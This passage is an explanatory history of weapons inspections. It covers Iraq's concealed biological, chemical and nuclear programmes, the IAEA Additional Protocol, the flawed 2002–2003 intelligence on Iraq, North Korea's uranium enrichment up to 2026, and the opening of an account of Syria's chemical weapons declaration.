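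Iraq withdrew both the account and the threat within ten days. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) describes a meeting in Baghdad on 17 August at which officials admitted filling 166 bombs (Iraq later said 157) and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. The deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, said Kamel had hidden all this from the senior leadership. That is hard to believe, because the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Security Council* (1995) records Saddam and his closest officials in February of that year discussing the biological file and how Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, might interpret it.

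On 20 August Ekeus was on his way to Baghdad airport when Iraqi officials diverted him to a chicken farm that they said belonged to Kamel. There he found a large collection of documents, computer disks and videos. The Independent reported that they looked surprisingly clean for material stored on a chicken farm. Altogether Iraq released more than a million pages on its weapons programmes. Only about 200 of the documents concerned biology, and many of those were copies of articles from foreign journals. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had chosen what to release and withheld the rest.

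Two days later Ekeus and colleagues questioned Kamel in Amman for about three hours, as UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records. By then the Iraqi government was rushing to disclose information before he could.

The new information also embarrassed the inspectors. In June UNSCOM had told the Security Council that it had a good overall picture of Iraq's missile and chemical programmes, according to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*. The chemical inspectors had good reason to be confident. They had destroyed hundreds of tonnes of mustard gas and nerve agent, and in April UNSCOM (1995) had published detailed figures for what Iraq had made. The total included 260 kilograms of VX, the most persistent of the nerve agents, which Iraq described as experimental. After inspectors confronted Iraq with the farm documents, it admitted to a much larger VX programme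 and eventually declared 3.9 tonnes, fifteen times as much. UNSCOM later wrote that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years, and that its favourable conclusions had generally come from taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

Inspectors' understanding of the nuclear programme changed less. The IAEA reported that Iraq handed over a 198-page progress report on weapon design at Al Atheer, which covered a later period than the papers seized in 1991. Inspectors also learned that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had begun a crash programme to make one bomb from enriched reactor fuel that was under safeguards. The old inspections were designed to catch only this kind of cheating, the diversion of safeguarded material.

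Inspectors had used shipping records to force Iraq to admit that it had a biological weapons programme before Kamel left, so accounts that credit him with exposing it get the order of events wrong. His departure led Iraq to disclose the weapons themselves, which inspectors could not have established by calculating from the records, and it saved years of work. UNSCOM (1995) said in December that without the disclosures its inquiries would have taken "considerable periods of time".

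*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a scholarly chapter on Iraq, argues that Saddam publicly admitted only what his opponents already knew, while secretly destroying other weapons. The dates of Iraq's admissions support the first claim. Iraq admitted enriching uranium after inspectors had filmed the calutrons, growing anthrax after they had counted the drums, and filling bombs after the man in charge had left the country.

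### The Additional Protocol

After these discoveries the IAEA began a reform called "93+2", whose first part used powers it already had. The second part needed new legal authority, so in 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states could add to their existing safeguards. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history by former inspectors, traces the protocol to events in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea.

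A state with the protocol in force must tell the IAEA about more than its uranium and plutonium. It must describe every building on a nuclear site, even those without nuclear material, and report its uranium mines, enrichment research and manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection, and take swipe samples like those that exposed Iraq's nuclear programme. The state can restrict what they see to protect commercial secrets, but it cannot use this to stop them checking for undeclared nuclear work.

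Undeclared sites elsewhere in the country are harder to inspect. The IAEA can ask to take environmental samples at any location it names. If the state says it cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in some other way, for instance at a neighbouring location. These powers are much weaker than those the Security Council imposed on Iraq after its defeat, in resolution 687, and no state has to accept the protocol.

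If it had been in force in Iraq in the 1980s, inspectors could have entered the new part of Tuwaitha and taken swipe samples from the walls, and would very probably have found the enrichment work. Al Atheer was a separate site with no declared nuclear material, so the IAEA could have asked for access only after it had learned of the site from a satellite image, a supplier or a defector.

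## Why was Iraq believed to have weapons it had destroyed?

In March 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq on the stated grounds that Saddam Hussein still had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme. But Iraq had destroyed almost all its banned weapons in 1991. Its earlier cheating did much to cause the false alarm.

### Destruction without witnesses

When UN inspectors caught Iraq moving its calutrons in the summer of 1991, Iraq still had many weapons they didn't know about. It had kept back about two thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all its biological weapons. Under resolution 687, the inspectors should have counted these weapons and supervised their destruction. Instead, Iraqi units burned them, blew them up or poured the chemicals into the ground. The Iraq Survey Group dates most of the chemical weapons'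 destruction to July 1991 and the rest to the end of that year.

Several Iraqi officials, speaking independently, later said they had kept the secret because they feared that if they admitted to still more weapons after being caught, the United States would attack and the regime might fall. In March 1992 Iraq told the inspectors that it had destroyed missiles and chemical munitions, but it kept hiding the biological part.

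The inspectors' method of subtraction, which had exposed the missing growth media, now counted against Iraq even where it had disarmed. If Iraqis had blown up some shells in a pit and kept no record, inspectors could not tell whether the shells had been destroyed or were sitting in a warehouse. Britain's official Iraq Inquiry records that UNSCOM could not account for about 16,000 unfilled munitions and 550 filled with mustard gas, mainly because Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret. The figures for the chemicals needed to make such agents also had a gap of about 4,000 tons.

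Some records that might have helped Iraq's case would also have exposed other violations. According to CIA findings cited in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, Iraq hid papers on how it had used up and destroyed its Scud missile propellant because they would have shown that it had made one of the ingredients itself. The security services had carried out much of the destruction, and Iraq refused to implicate them in any declaration. At Rashdiya, Iraq's centrifuge laboratory, workers stripped the building to its frame, removed the topsoil and built a replica with no detectable traces of enriched uranium, after which a clean building in Iraq did little to reassure inspectors.

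### The Cheater's Dilemma

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that sanctions would stay if Iraq's leaders denied everything, but that admitting more would confirm they had been lying and make the Security Council less likely to lift the sanctions. She also argues that Saddam could not rely on his subordinates to carry out his orders.

In 1995, Iraqi officials argued about whether to acknowledge the country's biological programme. Tariq Aziz wanted to admit it. Hussein Kamel objected that Iraq had hidden its biological weapons inside its chemical declarations, so admitting the programme would reopen every file. They compromised that July by admitting that Iraq had made biological agents but not weapons, which hardly anyone could believe.

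The same fear applied even to small items. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), a blog post on a book by Gudrun Harrer, gives the example of a filament-winding machine that the inspectors seemed to have forgotten. Declaring it would only have prompted them to ask what else was missing. The post also quotes Jafar, a leading Iraqi nuclear scientist, who recalled that "one cover-up led to another, and another".

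Braut-Hegghammer (2023) gave examples of the second problem in a lecture based on captured records and the private papers of Iraqi scientists and officials. Ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to cooperate with the inspectors, but some still refused. Some people hid centrifuge designs and other documents in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall. When scientists proposed new weapons work around 2000, their superiors told them that UN resolutions forbade it. Saddam himself kept asking whether Iraq had any active programmes.

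Saddam's senior officials did not always believe his denials either. In 1998 he told them he feared they might think Iraq still had hidden weapons, and added, "We have nothing; not even one screw." If they could not be sure, a foreign intelligence service had little chance of learning the truth from them.

*Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts much of this but blames Washington more. A threat works only if the target thinks complying will end the punishment, and the United States gave Iraq little reason to think so. In March 1997 the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said her government did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The following year Congress made overthrowing Saddam American policy. Iraq's lack of incentive to comply is a better explanation than disobedient officials for why it stopped cooperating in 1998, but it doesn't explain why Saddam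 let inspectors return in 2002, when he had even less reason to expect a reward.

### Was Saddam bluffing Iran?

After the invasion, many people came to believe that Saddam had deliberately left doubts about his weapons to deter Iran. UN inspectors had suggested a version of this to Washington and London as early as 1992. The Iraq Survey Group reported that he and many other Iraqis thought chemical weapons had saved the country in the Iran-Iraq war, and it concluded that he meant to resume making them when sanctions ended and conditions were favourable.

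But wanting weapons in the future is different from pretending to have them already. *Sanctions with Inspectors* found no new evidence of a bluff in the Iraqi records, but it did find that Iraqi officials feared the United States would punish them for each new admission.

Braut-Hegghammer found Iraqi correspondence that also counts against the idea that Iraq was bluffing. In early 2002, the regime considered printing its past weapons declarations in newspapers to rebut American and British accusations. Officials objected that this would break Iraq's non-proliferation obligations, expose its former suppliers and reveal military details of its missiles. Military security was not a main theme of their objections and came up only in connection with the missiles. A government trying to keep Iran unsure about its weapons would probably not have considered publishing the declarations, or would have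 rejected the idea for that reason.

Saddam may still have found Iranian doubts useful, even if he had not set out to create them. After his capture, he told American interrogators that it had been a mistake to destroy weapons without UN supervision. When they asked whether it had also been a mistake not to disclose everything, he called it a very good question but never answered it.

### The estimate of October 2002

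In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had mobile plants for making biological weapons, and had resumed production of chemical weapons and built up a stockpile of 100 to 500 metric tons. The Silberman-Robb Commission's official *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) calls the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about these weapons.

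The agencies had made the opposite mistake before the Gulf War. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, and then learned how much of the programme they had missed. For the next ten years they suspected that Iraq would restart the programme but admitted they had no firm evidence that it had. As late as December 2000 they saw no major steps towards rebuilding it.

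US intelligence agencies changed their minds about Iraq's nuclear programme because of some aluminium tubes. In 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength tubes, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way there. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be for 81-millimetre rockets. But the army's experts on conventional weapons thought they were a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident.

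In 1996, Iraq had declared rockets that used tubes of exactly the same dimensions and material. When Iraq said the new tubes were also for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The Silberman-Robb Commission concluded that the analysts had made their theory almost impossible to disprove by treating both confirming and contradictory facts as support for it.

The claim about mobile biological laboratories came mainly from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. People inside the CIA had serious doubts about him before Colin Powell, by then secretary of state, presented the American case to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Nobody told Powell about these doubts, even though he was trying to remove dubious material from his speech. The estimate and the speech also used information from another source whom American intelligence had already identified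 as a fabricator.

A third claim, that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, involved documents that turned out to be forgeries. Lord Butler's official review of British intelligence defended the British version of the claim because it had not depended on those documents. But the review also found that British analysts tended to overreact to their earlier errors.

The Silberman-Robb Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, although they worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage doubt. The commission had no authority to investigate how politicians used the intelligence, so it did not determine whether the government exaggerated what the analysts reported.

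It also considered the suspicion of Iraq reasonable. The estimate presented an assumption as if secret evidence had confirmed it. If the estimate had openly relied on Iraq's past behaviour, it would still have been wrong, but far easier to defend.

### What the searches found

Inspectors returned in November 2002 under Hans Blix, who led the UN's new inspection body, and Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA. They found missiles that could fly about 30 kilometres beyond the permitted 150, but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. The IAEA agreed with the Department of Energy that the aluminium tubes were not directly suited to centrifuges.

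Iraq now allowed inspectors into sites even without Iraqi escorts, but its efforts to avoid trouble looked suspicious. Officials told staff never to use the words "nerve gas" in any communication, though Iraq had none. They removed some previously disclosed dual-use information from Iraq's new declaration, which ran to thousands of pages, because they feared someone would call it a violation. Braut-Hegghammer also blames the IAEA, which took weeks to report that Iraq had answered questions about the tubes and the alleged uranium purchases.

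Blix thought Iraq's proposals could have resolved the remaining questions within months, perhaps weeks. Resolving them might not have prevented the invasion. President Bush had reportedly told a group of senators in March 2002, referring to Saddam Hussein, "we're taking him out." *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) describes a continuing dispute between scholars who think the war was mainly about the feared weapons and those who think it was about preserving American dominance.

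After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group could search without the Iraqi government's permission. Its head, Charles Duelfer, presented its findings to the Senate in October 2004, as Arms Control Today reported in *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (2004). It found that:

- Iraq had not tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991, and that ability had steadily decayed;
- the aluminium tubes were best explained by the rocket programme;
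- there were no credible signs that Iraq had resumed making chemical munitions;
- Saddam still hoped to have such weapons again once sanctions had gone.

### How much should an empty search count?

A short calculation shows how reasonable people could stay convinced after inspectors found nothing. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any intelligence agency.

Suppose that, before a search, an analyst puts the chance that a state has hidden weapons at 80 per cent because it has cheated before. For a state with a good record, she would say 20 per cent. She also needs to estimate how likely the inspectors are to miss any weapons that exist. If the initial probability is *p* and the chance of missing them is *m*, Bayes' rule gives the probability of hidden weapons after an empty search as

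*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

This assumes that inspectors never "find" weapons that are not there.

| Chance of missing real weapons | State with a good record (starts at 20%) | State that has cheated (starts at 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 78% |
| 50% | 11% | 67% |
| 10% | 2% | 29% |

If the analyst thinks the state is very good at hiding things, the empty search lowers her estimate only from 80 to 78 per cent. If she thinks the inspectors would probably have found any weapons, her estimate falls to 29 per cent. How far the search can move her from her initial suspicion depends on *m*, the assumed chance of missing the weapons. The search multiplies her odds by *m*, so odds of 4 to 1 become 3.6 to 1 when *m* is 90 per cent.

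Iraq's record both raised the initial suspicion and made analysts think that inspectors would miss things. More searches help less than one might expect. If analysts start out 80 per cent sure that weapons exist, and five independent searches find nothing, their estimate falls only to 70 per cent if each search had a 90 per cent chance of missing the weapons. Real searches are not independent if they all overlook the same hiding place, so repeating them lowers the estimate even less.

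Analysts could even become more suspicious after finding nothing. Suppose they think there is an 80 per cent chance that a state is hiding weapons, and that a suspiciously clean site is twice as likely if it is hiding them as if it is not. Finding such a site would double the odds and raise their estimate to 89 per cent. Some American analysts reasoned roughly this way when they treated evidence against their theory as a sign of successful concealment.

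A better estimate would have accounted for how likely inspectors were to miss each type of weapon. A nuclear programme needs large plants, specialised imports and many staff, and inspectors had already spent seven years uncovering Iraq's. By March 2003, their failure to find a new one should have been treated as strong evidence that there wasn't one. A few hundred old mustard shells could fit in a single building, and no search of a country the size of Iraq could have ruled them out. The Iraq Survey Group was still recovering small numbers of pre-1991 chemical munitions in mid-2004.

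## Did North Korea enrich uranium in secret while its reactors were frozen?

In 2002, American analysts were tracking North Korean attempts to buy aluminium tubes. They concluded that North Korea was building a secret plant to enrich uranium, although it had agreed in 1994 to freeze its nuclear programme. They were right that North Korea wanted the tubes for enrichment, though they were misreading Iraq's purchases of similar tubes at the same time. North Korea had almost certainly been collecting enrichment equipment for several years, but nobody has shown publicly that it enriched any uranium before the 1994 agreement collapsed at the end of 2002.

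### Why a centrifuge plant is easier to hide

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A reactor produces plutonium when the uranium-238 in its fuel absorbs neutrons. Workers then dissolve the spent fuel in acid at a heavily shielded reprocessing plant and extract the plutonium chemically.

The uranium route does not require a reactor. Most countries that enrich uranium today use gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, drift towards the wall and leave the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect more than a hundred in a cascade, where each stage enriches it a little further.

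| Sign | Reactor and reprocessing plant | Centrifuge plant |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Distinctive, with heavy shielding | Looks like an ordinary factory |
| Heat | A cooling tower, or warm water entering a river | Little more than a light factory gives off |
| Emissions | Steam, and radioactive gases from dissolved fuel | Almost none |
| Foreign purchases | Few for North Korea's simple graphite reactors | Special steel, aluminium alloys, magnets and electronics |

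Analysts can still track North Korea's plutonium work by satellite. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) links steam generation to several stages of reprocessing. Centrifuges are easiest to detect while a government is still trying to buy them. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited North Korea repeatedly. In *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010), he thought that only the supply of specialty materials and parts would limit how many more plants the country could build.

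### The bargain of 1994

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In the early 1990s the IAEA suspected the country of separating more plutonium than it had reported. The government refused the inspections that might have settled the matter, and it threatened to leave the treaty. The Agreed Framework of October 1994 ended the crisis.

North Korea froze its small working reactor at Yongbyon, two larger ones under construction and its reprocessing plant. It also put the reactor's spent fuel, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs, into storage under IAEA monitoring. In return, as NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear threats, sets out, North Korea was to receive:

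- two light-water reactors, with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, by 2003;
- 150,000 tons of heavy fuel oil by October 1995, and then 500,000 tons a year until the first reactor was ready;
- formal American assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

Light-water reactors also produce plutonium, but it is much less suitable for bombs. Both sides promised to move towards normal political and economic relations.

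American critics disliked paying a government to stop breaking a treaty. According to a Hoover Institution article, the deal did stop plutonium production, but only temporarily and "at heavy cost".

### Did the agreement forbid enrichment?

The *Agreed Framework* does not mention enrichment, and its freeze covered only the graphite reactors and related facilities. But it also required North Korea to "consistently take steps to implement" the 1992 *Joint Declaration of the Denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula*, in which North and South Korea agreed not to "possess nuclear reprocessing and uranium enrichment facilities".

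A finished enrichment plant would clearly have broken the 1992 declaration, which banned enrichment facilities. It would also have broken the Agreed Framework, which required North Korea to take steps to implement the declaration. But by 2002 North Korea had probably acquired only designs, sample machines and parts, and the case that this was a violation is weaker. A lawyer could argue that stored parts are not a facility. The Agreed Framework also tolerated some delay in carrying out the declaration, since it froze North Korea's reprocessing plant but left it standing, even though the declaration banned reprocessing and enrichment facilities in the same sentence.

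That defence is weak given the purpose of the deal. The United States was paying North Korea to stop producing bomb material, and a second, hidden way of making it would have defeated that purpose.

The NPT allows peaceful enrichment under safeguards, so buying components would not by itself have proved a breach of the treaty or of North Korea's safeguards agreement. No one could check whether the country had gone further. The 1992 declaration allowed inspectors to visit only places that one side had selected and both sides had agreed on, under procedures to be set by a joint commission, and the two Koreas never agreed on those procedures. The IAEA monitored the frozen plants at Yongbyon, but the Agreed Framework postponed routine inspection of other facilities until the parties had signed a supply contract for the new reactors.

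### Khan's centrifuges and the tubes

The Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan ran the Kahuta enrichment plant using designs he had taken from Urenco, a European enrichment company, and he sold the technology abroad. Hecker believes that North Korea began work on enrichment in the 1970s or 1980s but did not try to speed it up until it dealt with Khan in the 1990s. He cites David Albright and Paul Brannan, who found that North Korean technicians had trained at Khan's laboratory and that North Korea had bought equipment through companies in China. Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf wrote in his memoirs that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges.

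North Korea could use two dozen centrifuges as models to copy, but it would need thousands to make a bomb. It therefore tried to buy materials in bulk, including high-strength aluminium tubes. In 2003 European governments had a ship stopped that was carrying about 22 tonnes of these tubes from Hamburg. The tubes matched the outer casing of Urenco's G-2 centrifuge, which Khan had copied as the P-2. The CIA had believed Iraq's narrower tubes were for the rotor, the part that spins inside the casing.

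Later evidence supports the identification. Arms Control Wonk's *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* reports that customs data on components North Korea imported in the early 2000s fit the P-2. The centrifuges North Korea eventually showed to foreigners also had aluminium casings.

In a November 2002 paper for Congress, the CIA said that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough weapons-grade uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. This went further than the purchases could justify, because purchase records can show that a buyer wants a plant and roughly how big it might be, but not whether the buyer can make it work. The CIA did not publicly identify a site.

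### What did Kelly's hosts admit?

James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, visited Pyongyang in early October 2002. According to the Center for American Progress, a research institute in Washington, he told the North Koreans that American intelligence had discovered a secret programme to make highly enriched uranium for weapons. On the second day Kang Sok Ju, the first vice foreign minister, replied defiantly, and Kelly and his colleagues understood him to have acknowledged the programme.

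North Korea soon denied this, saying Kang had claimed only that the country was entitled to possess nuclear weapons, and even stronger ones, in the face of American threats. Neither government has published a full transcript. Kelly's whole delegation heard an admission, which is some evidence that Kang made one, but they arrived expecting either a confession or a lie and could easily have mistaken an ambiguous boast for a confession. North Korean officials then denied any enrichment for almost seven years, including to Hecker on each of his six visits before 2010.

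The Agreed Framework collapsed within three months. In November the consortium that supplied the oil stopped deliveries. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002) records that North Korea disabled the seals and cameras at Yongbyon in December. The agency's on-site monitoring ended on the last day of the year, and in January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. In an article reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, Jonathan Pollack writes that the United States and North Korea together unravelled "with stunning rapidity" almost a decade of diplomacy.

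### Lower confidence, then traces of uranium

By 2007 American intelligence agencies sounded less certain. Joseph DeTrani, who coordinated intelligence on North Korea, told a Senate committee that February that the agencies still had high confidence that North Korea had bought equipment for a large enrichment programme, but only moderate confidence that the programme still existed. The distinction was sensible, because the agencies had good evidence of purchases in about 2002 and much less about what had happened since. But many people took it as a retreat, and after the failure over Iraq some suspected another false alarm.

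North Korea then provided new evidence, apparently by accident. In late 2007 it gave American officials samples of its aluminium tubes to show that it had used them for something other than enrichment, and in 2008 it handed over about 18,000 pages of records from its reactor. According to press reports citing American officials, laboratories found traces of highly enriched uranium on both the tube samples and the records.

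The particles were hard to reconcile with the claim that North Korea had no enrichment programme, but they did not prove that it had enriched uranium itself. Used centrifuges carry particles from earlier use, and the IAEA had traced similar particles in Iran largely to secondhand Pakistani parts. The traces in North Korea could have come from Khan's machines or from people who had handled them.

### The hall at Yongbyon

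North Korea eventually ended the doubt by disclosing its enrichment work. In September 2009, after its second nuclear test, it told the UN Security Council that its experimental enrichment had succeeded. A year later, officials at Yongbyon told a visiting former American envoy, Jack Pritchard, that they had an enrichment plant. Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* reports that foreign ministry officials in Pyongyang were surprised that he knew. Pritchard told them that the world would doubt their peaceful intentions unless inspectors, or at least the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, saw the plant.

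On 12 November 2010 Hecker and two Stanford colleagues looked down from an observation deck on two long halls. He had expected a few small cascades. The chief engineer said there were 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, making fuel for a small light-water reactor under construction nearby. The engineer denied that they were Khan's simplest type and said their rotors contained iron, so Hecker inferred that they were most likely P-2s. His hosts hurried him through, and he could not confirm that the machines were running.

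The chief engineer said the plant had a capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment capacity, or four for each centrifuge. It takes about 200 units to make a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium, so the plant could make about 40 kilograms a year. That is enough for roughly two simple bombs, close to what the CIA had predicted, although at least five years later than the earliest date the agency gave.

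Making reactor fuel was a plausible civilian purpose, but it involves most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Fuel enriched to 3.5 per cent contains about 28, so a plant making it has already removed four fifths of the uranium-238. To reach 90 per cent, the plant would have to remove nearly all of the rest, and its operators would need to rearrange the cascades. Hecker thought inspectors or instruments at the plant could easily detect that change.

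The Agreed Framework had collapsed seven years earlier, so the hall did not breach it. Hecker had visited the same building in February 2008, when it was a disabled workshop for reactor fuel, and his hosts said that work on the new plant had begun in April 2009. The hall matters to the earlier dispute because it appeared so quickly. Iran had needed about 20 years to buy, build and run cascades on this scale, and North Korea claimed to have done it in 19 months. Its engineers must have practised somewhere else, probably for years, and nobody outside the country has established where or when.

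No foreign government had publicly identified the plant, although it stood in a complex that satellites had photographed for decades. Hecker worried most that a similar plant, set up to make bomb material, existed elsewhere.

### A deception, a hedge or an exaggeration?

Many Americans concluded that North Korea had never meant to keep its word. Aoki (2018), in *The Domestic Politics of Implementation*, describes how the failure of the Agreed Framework and of later talks persuaded many people that cooperation could not restrain the programme. North Korea dealt with Khan while it was receiving American oil, and its years of flat denials fit a planned deception. But it also gave up the larger part of its future plutonium supply, which is hard to explain if it planned to deceive from the start. One of its unfinished reactors, which had been close to completion in the mid-1990s, had become what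 a Yongbyon official called ruined concrete and scrap iron by 2010.

Others see the enrichment effort as a hedge in case the United States broke its promises. Congress resisted paying for the new reactors, oil deliveries ran late, and workers did not pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002, although the first reactor had been due by 2003. 38 North's *Bad History* (2017), an essay on a website about North Korea, argues that the ruling family had wanted better relations with Washington since 1988 to avoid depending too much on China. If so, enrichment was insurance against that relationship failing. This explanation is weaker if the effort began before the delays, as Hecker's dates suggest.

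Washington may also have exaggerated an early effort, though the centrifuge hall North Korea revealed in 2010 makes it hard to believe that the earlier effort amounted to little. The 2002 intelligence was based mostly on North Korea's purchases, and the agencies' lower confidence in 2007 suggests that they had lost track of the plant they had described.

The best explanation is that North Korea pursued uranium enrichment as a hedge in case the deal failed. This accounts for both its real sacrifice in giving up the large reactors and its purchases from Khan. North Korea could have started hedging before the Americans fell behind on their commitments, because it didn't trust them. It was still a deception, since North Korea took the benefits of the deal while concealing work that the deal was meant to rule out.

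### Did ending the deal make things worse?

Hecker has long argued that Washington traded a distant danger for an immediate one. In 2002 enrichment was probably years from producing a bomb, while the plutonium in the stored fuel was under IAEA camera surveillance but only months from use. When the deal collapsed, North Korea reprocessed that fuel. In January 2004 Hecker's hosts handed him a sample of the resulting metal, and he writes that the country used this plutonium in its nuclear test. By 2010 he estimated its stock at 24 to 42 kilograms, enough for four to eight simple bombs.

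North Korea chose to remove the monitors and reprocess the fuel, so the United States was not solely responsible. Any American president would have found it hard to keep sending oil to a government that was apparently cheating. But Washington could have demanded answers about enrichment while keeping the freeze. It had done something similar over Kumchang-ri, an underground site that American intelligence suspected of hiding nuclear work. Under a joint statement of March 1999, which CISAC's *Negotiating with North Korea* (2008) reprints, the two governments settled the matter with visits, and the visitors found empty tunnels.

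A visit to inspect enrichment would have been harder to arrange, because the Americans had no agreed site to ask for and North Korea denied that the programme existed. Negotiations might have dragged on while the centrifuge work continued. Hecker is still persuasive about the immediate harm, because Washington had no urgent reason to put the stored fuel at risk over the suspected plant.

Uranium has turned out to matter more in the long run than he expected. In 2010 he thought the new plant did not fundamentally change the security position of the United States or its allies. North Korea can now probably make hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, while the Institute for Science and International Security estimates that a recent reprocessing campaign yielded four to six kilograms of plutonium. A uranium bomb needs several times as much material, but that much uranium would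 still be enough for many more bombs.

### Yongbyon, Kangson and beyond

Hecker's fear of a second plant was justified. *Suspect Enrichment Facility in the DPRK*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, shows that satellites photographed a large hall under construction in 2002 at Kangson, on the edge of Pyongyang. Its layout resembles that of the Yongbyon plant, whose halls are 93 metres long, like the original halls at Khan's plant in Pakistan. Independent researchers publicly identified Kangson as a suspected enrichment plant only in 2018. The 2002 image suggests that the CIA may have been right about a plant under construction, but it cannot show when North Korea installed centrifuges there.

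The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and published material. Since 2024 that material has included North Korea's own photographs of its leader, Kim Jong Un, walking among centrifuges.

| Site | Latest evidence |
|---|---|
| Yongbyon, original plant | A new extension, under construction from mid-September 2026 and complete on the outside by late October |
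| Yongbyon, second plant | A two-storey building with room for up to 28 cascades, which Kim visited in June 2026 |
| Kangson | An annex built in 2024, with signs that it began operating in January 2026 |
| Kusong | A suspected enrichment site |

The information on Kangson and the second Yongbyon plant comes from an IAEA report of 28 August 2026, summarised in Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026). IAEA director general Rafael Grossi announced the newest extension on 18 November, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) names Kusong. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that the North was running four enrichment plants, but the IAEA has not confirmed this.

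North Korean media did not say where Kim's June visit took place. The IAEA identified the location by comparing the photographs with satellite images taken during construction. That construction began in mid-December 2024, according to CSIS, a research institute in Washington, and in June 2025 Grossi said publicly that the building resembled Kangson. Outsiders therefore spotted the plant within about six months. They had a known site to watch and a similar building to compare it with, but neither would help them find a plant hidden in an ordinary factory elsewhere.

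Estimates of the number of centrifuges in the building differ by about a factor of two. The London verification organisation VERTIC estimates about 9,184, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*. 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) cites another expert's figure of about 4,600. Both estimates assume 28 cascades, but the first implies 328 centrifuges in each and the second about 164. At four units of separative work per centrifuge, the plant could make roughly 180 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year by the first estimate, or 90 by the second.

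Using its higher count, VERTIC estimates that all the known plants together could produce about 375 kilograms a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). The existing stock is just as uncertain. VERTIC's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* puts the upper limit on total production by the end of 2025 at 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes. Its earlier estimate, for the end of 2023, was 280 kilograms to 2.1 tonnes.

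North Korea no longer claims the centrifuges are for electricity. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) quotes state media as saying that the country's capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years. Experts cited by The Straits Times think the government wants recognition as a nuclear power so it can demand an end to sanctions. That would give it a reason to advertise plants it once denied having.

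## What did Syria leave out when it declared its chemical weapons?

When Syria joined the CWC in 2013, it declared a large chemical arsenal and allowed other countries to take it away, but it left part of its programme out of the declaration. Unlike North Korea, which expelled its inspectors and years later put its centrifuges on show, Syria let inspectors in. The OPCW's staff doubted the declaration from 2014 onwards, but they did not find a significant hidden cache of munitions until May 2026, seventeen months after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad.

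### The bargain after Ghouta

On 21 August 2013, in the third year of the Syrian civil war, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. Death counts range from 1,144 to 1,466, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. A UN investigation confirmed that sarin had been used on a fairly large scale. The Syrian government blamed rebels, and the United States threatened air strikes.

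Russia, Assad's ally, then proposed that Syria put its chemical weapons under international control. *OPCW reinstates Syria's rights under Chemical Weapons Convention*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, credits this proposal with resolving the crisis. The Times of Israel's *Syria has started destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials, UN envoy says* gives more weight to the threatened strikes and says that Moscow and Washington both pressured Assad. Without the threat, he probably would not have given up the weapons at that moment.

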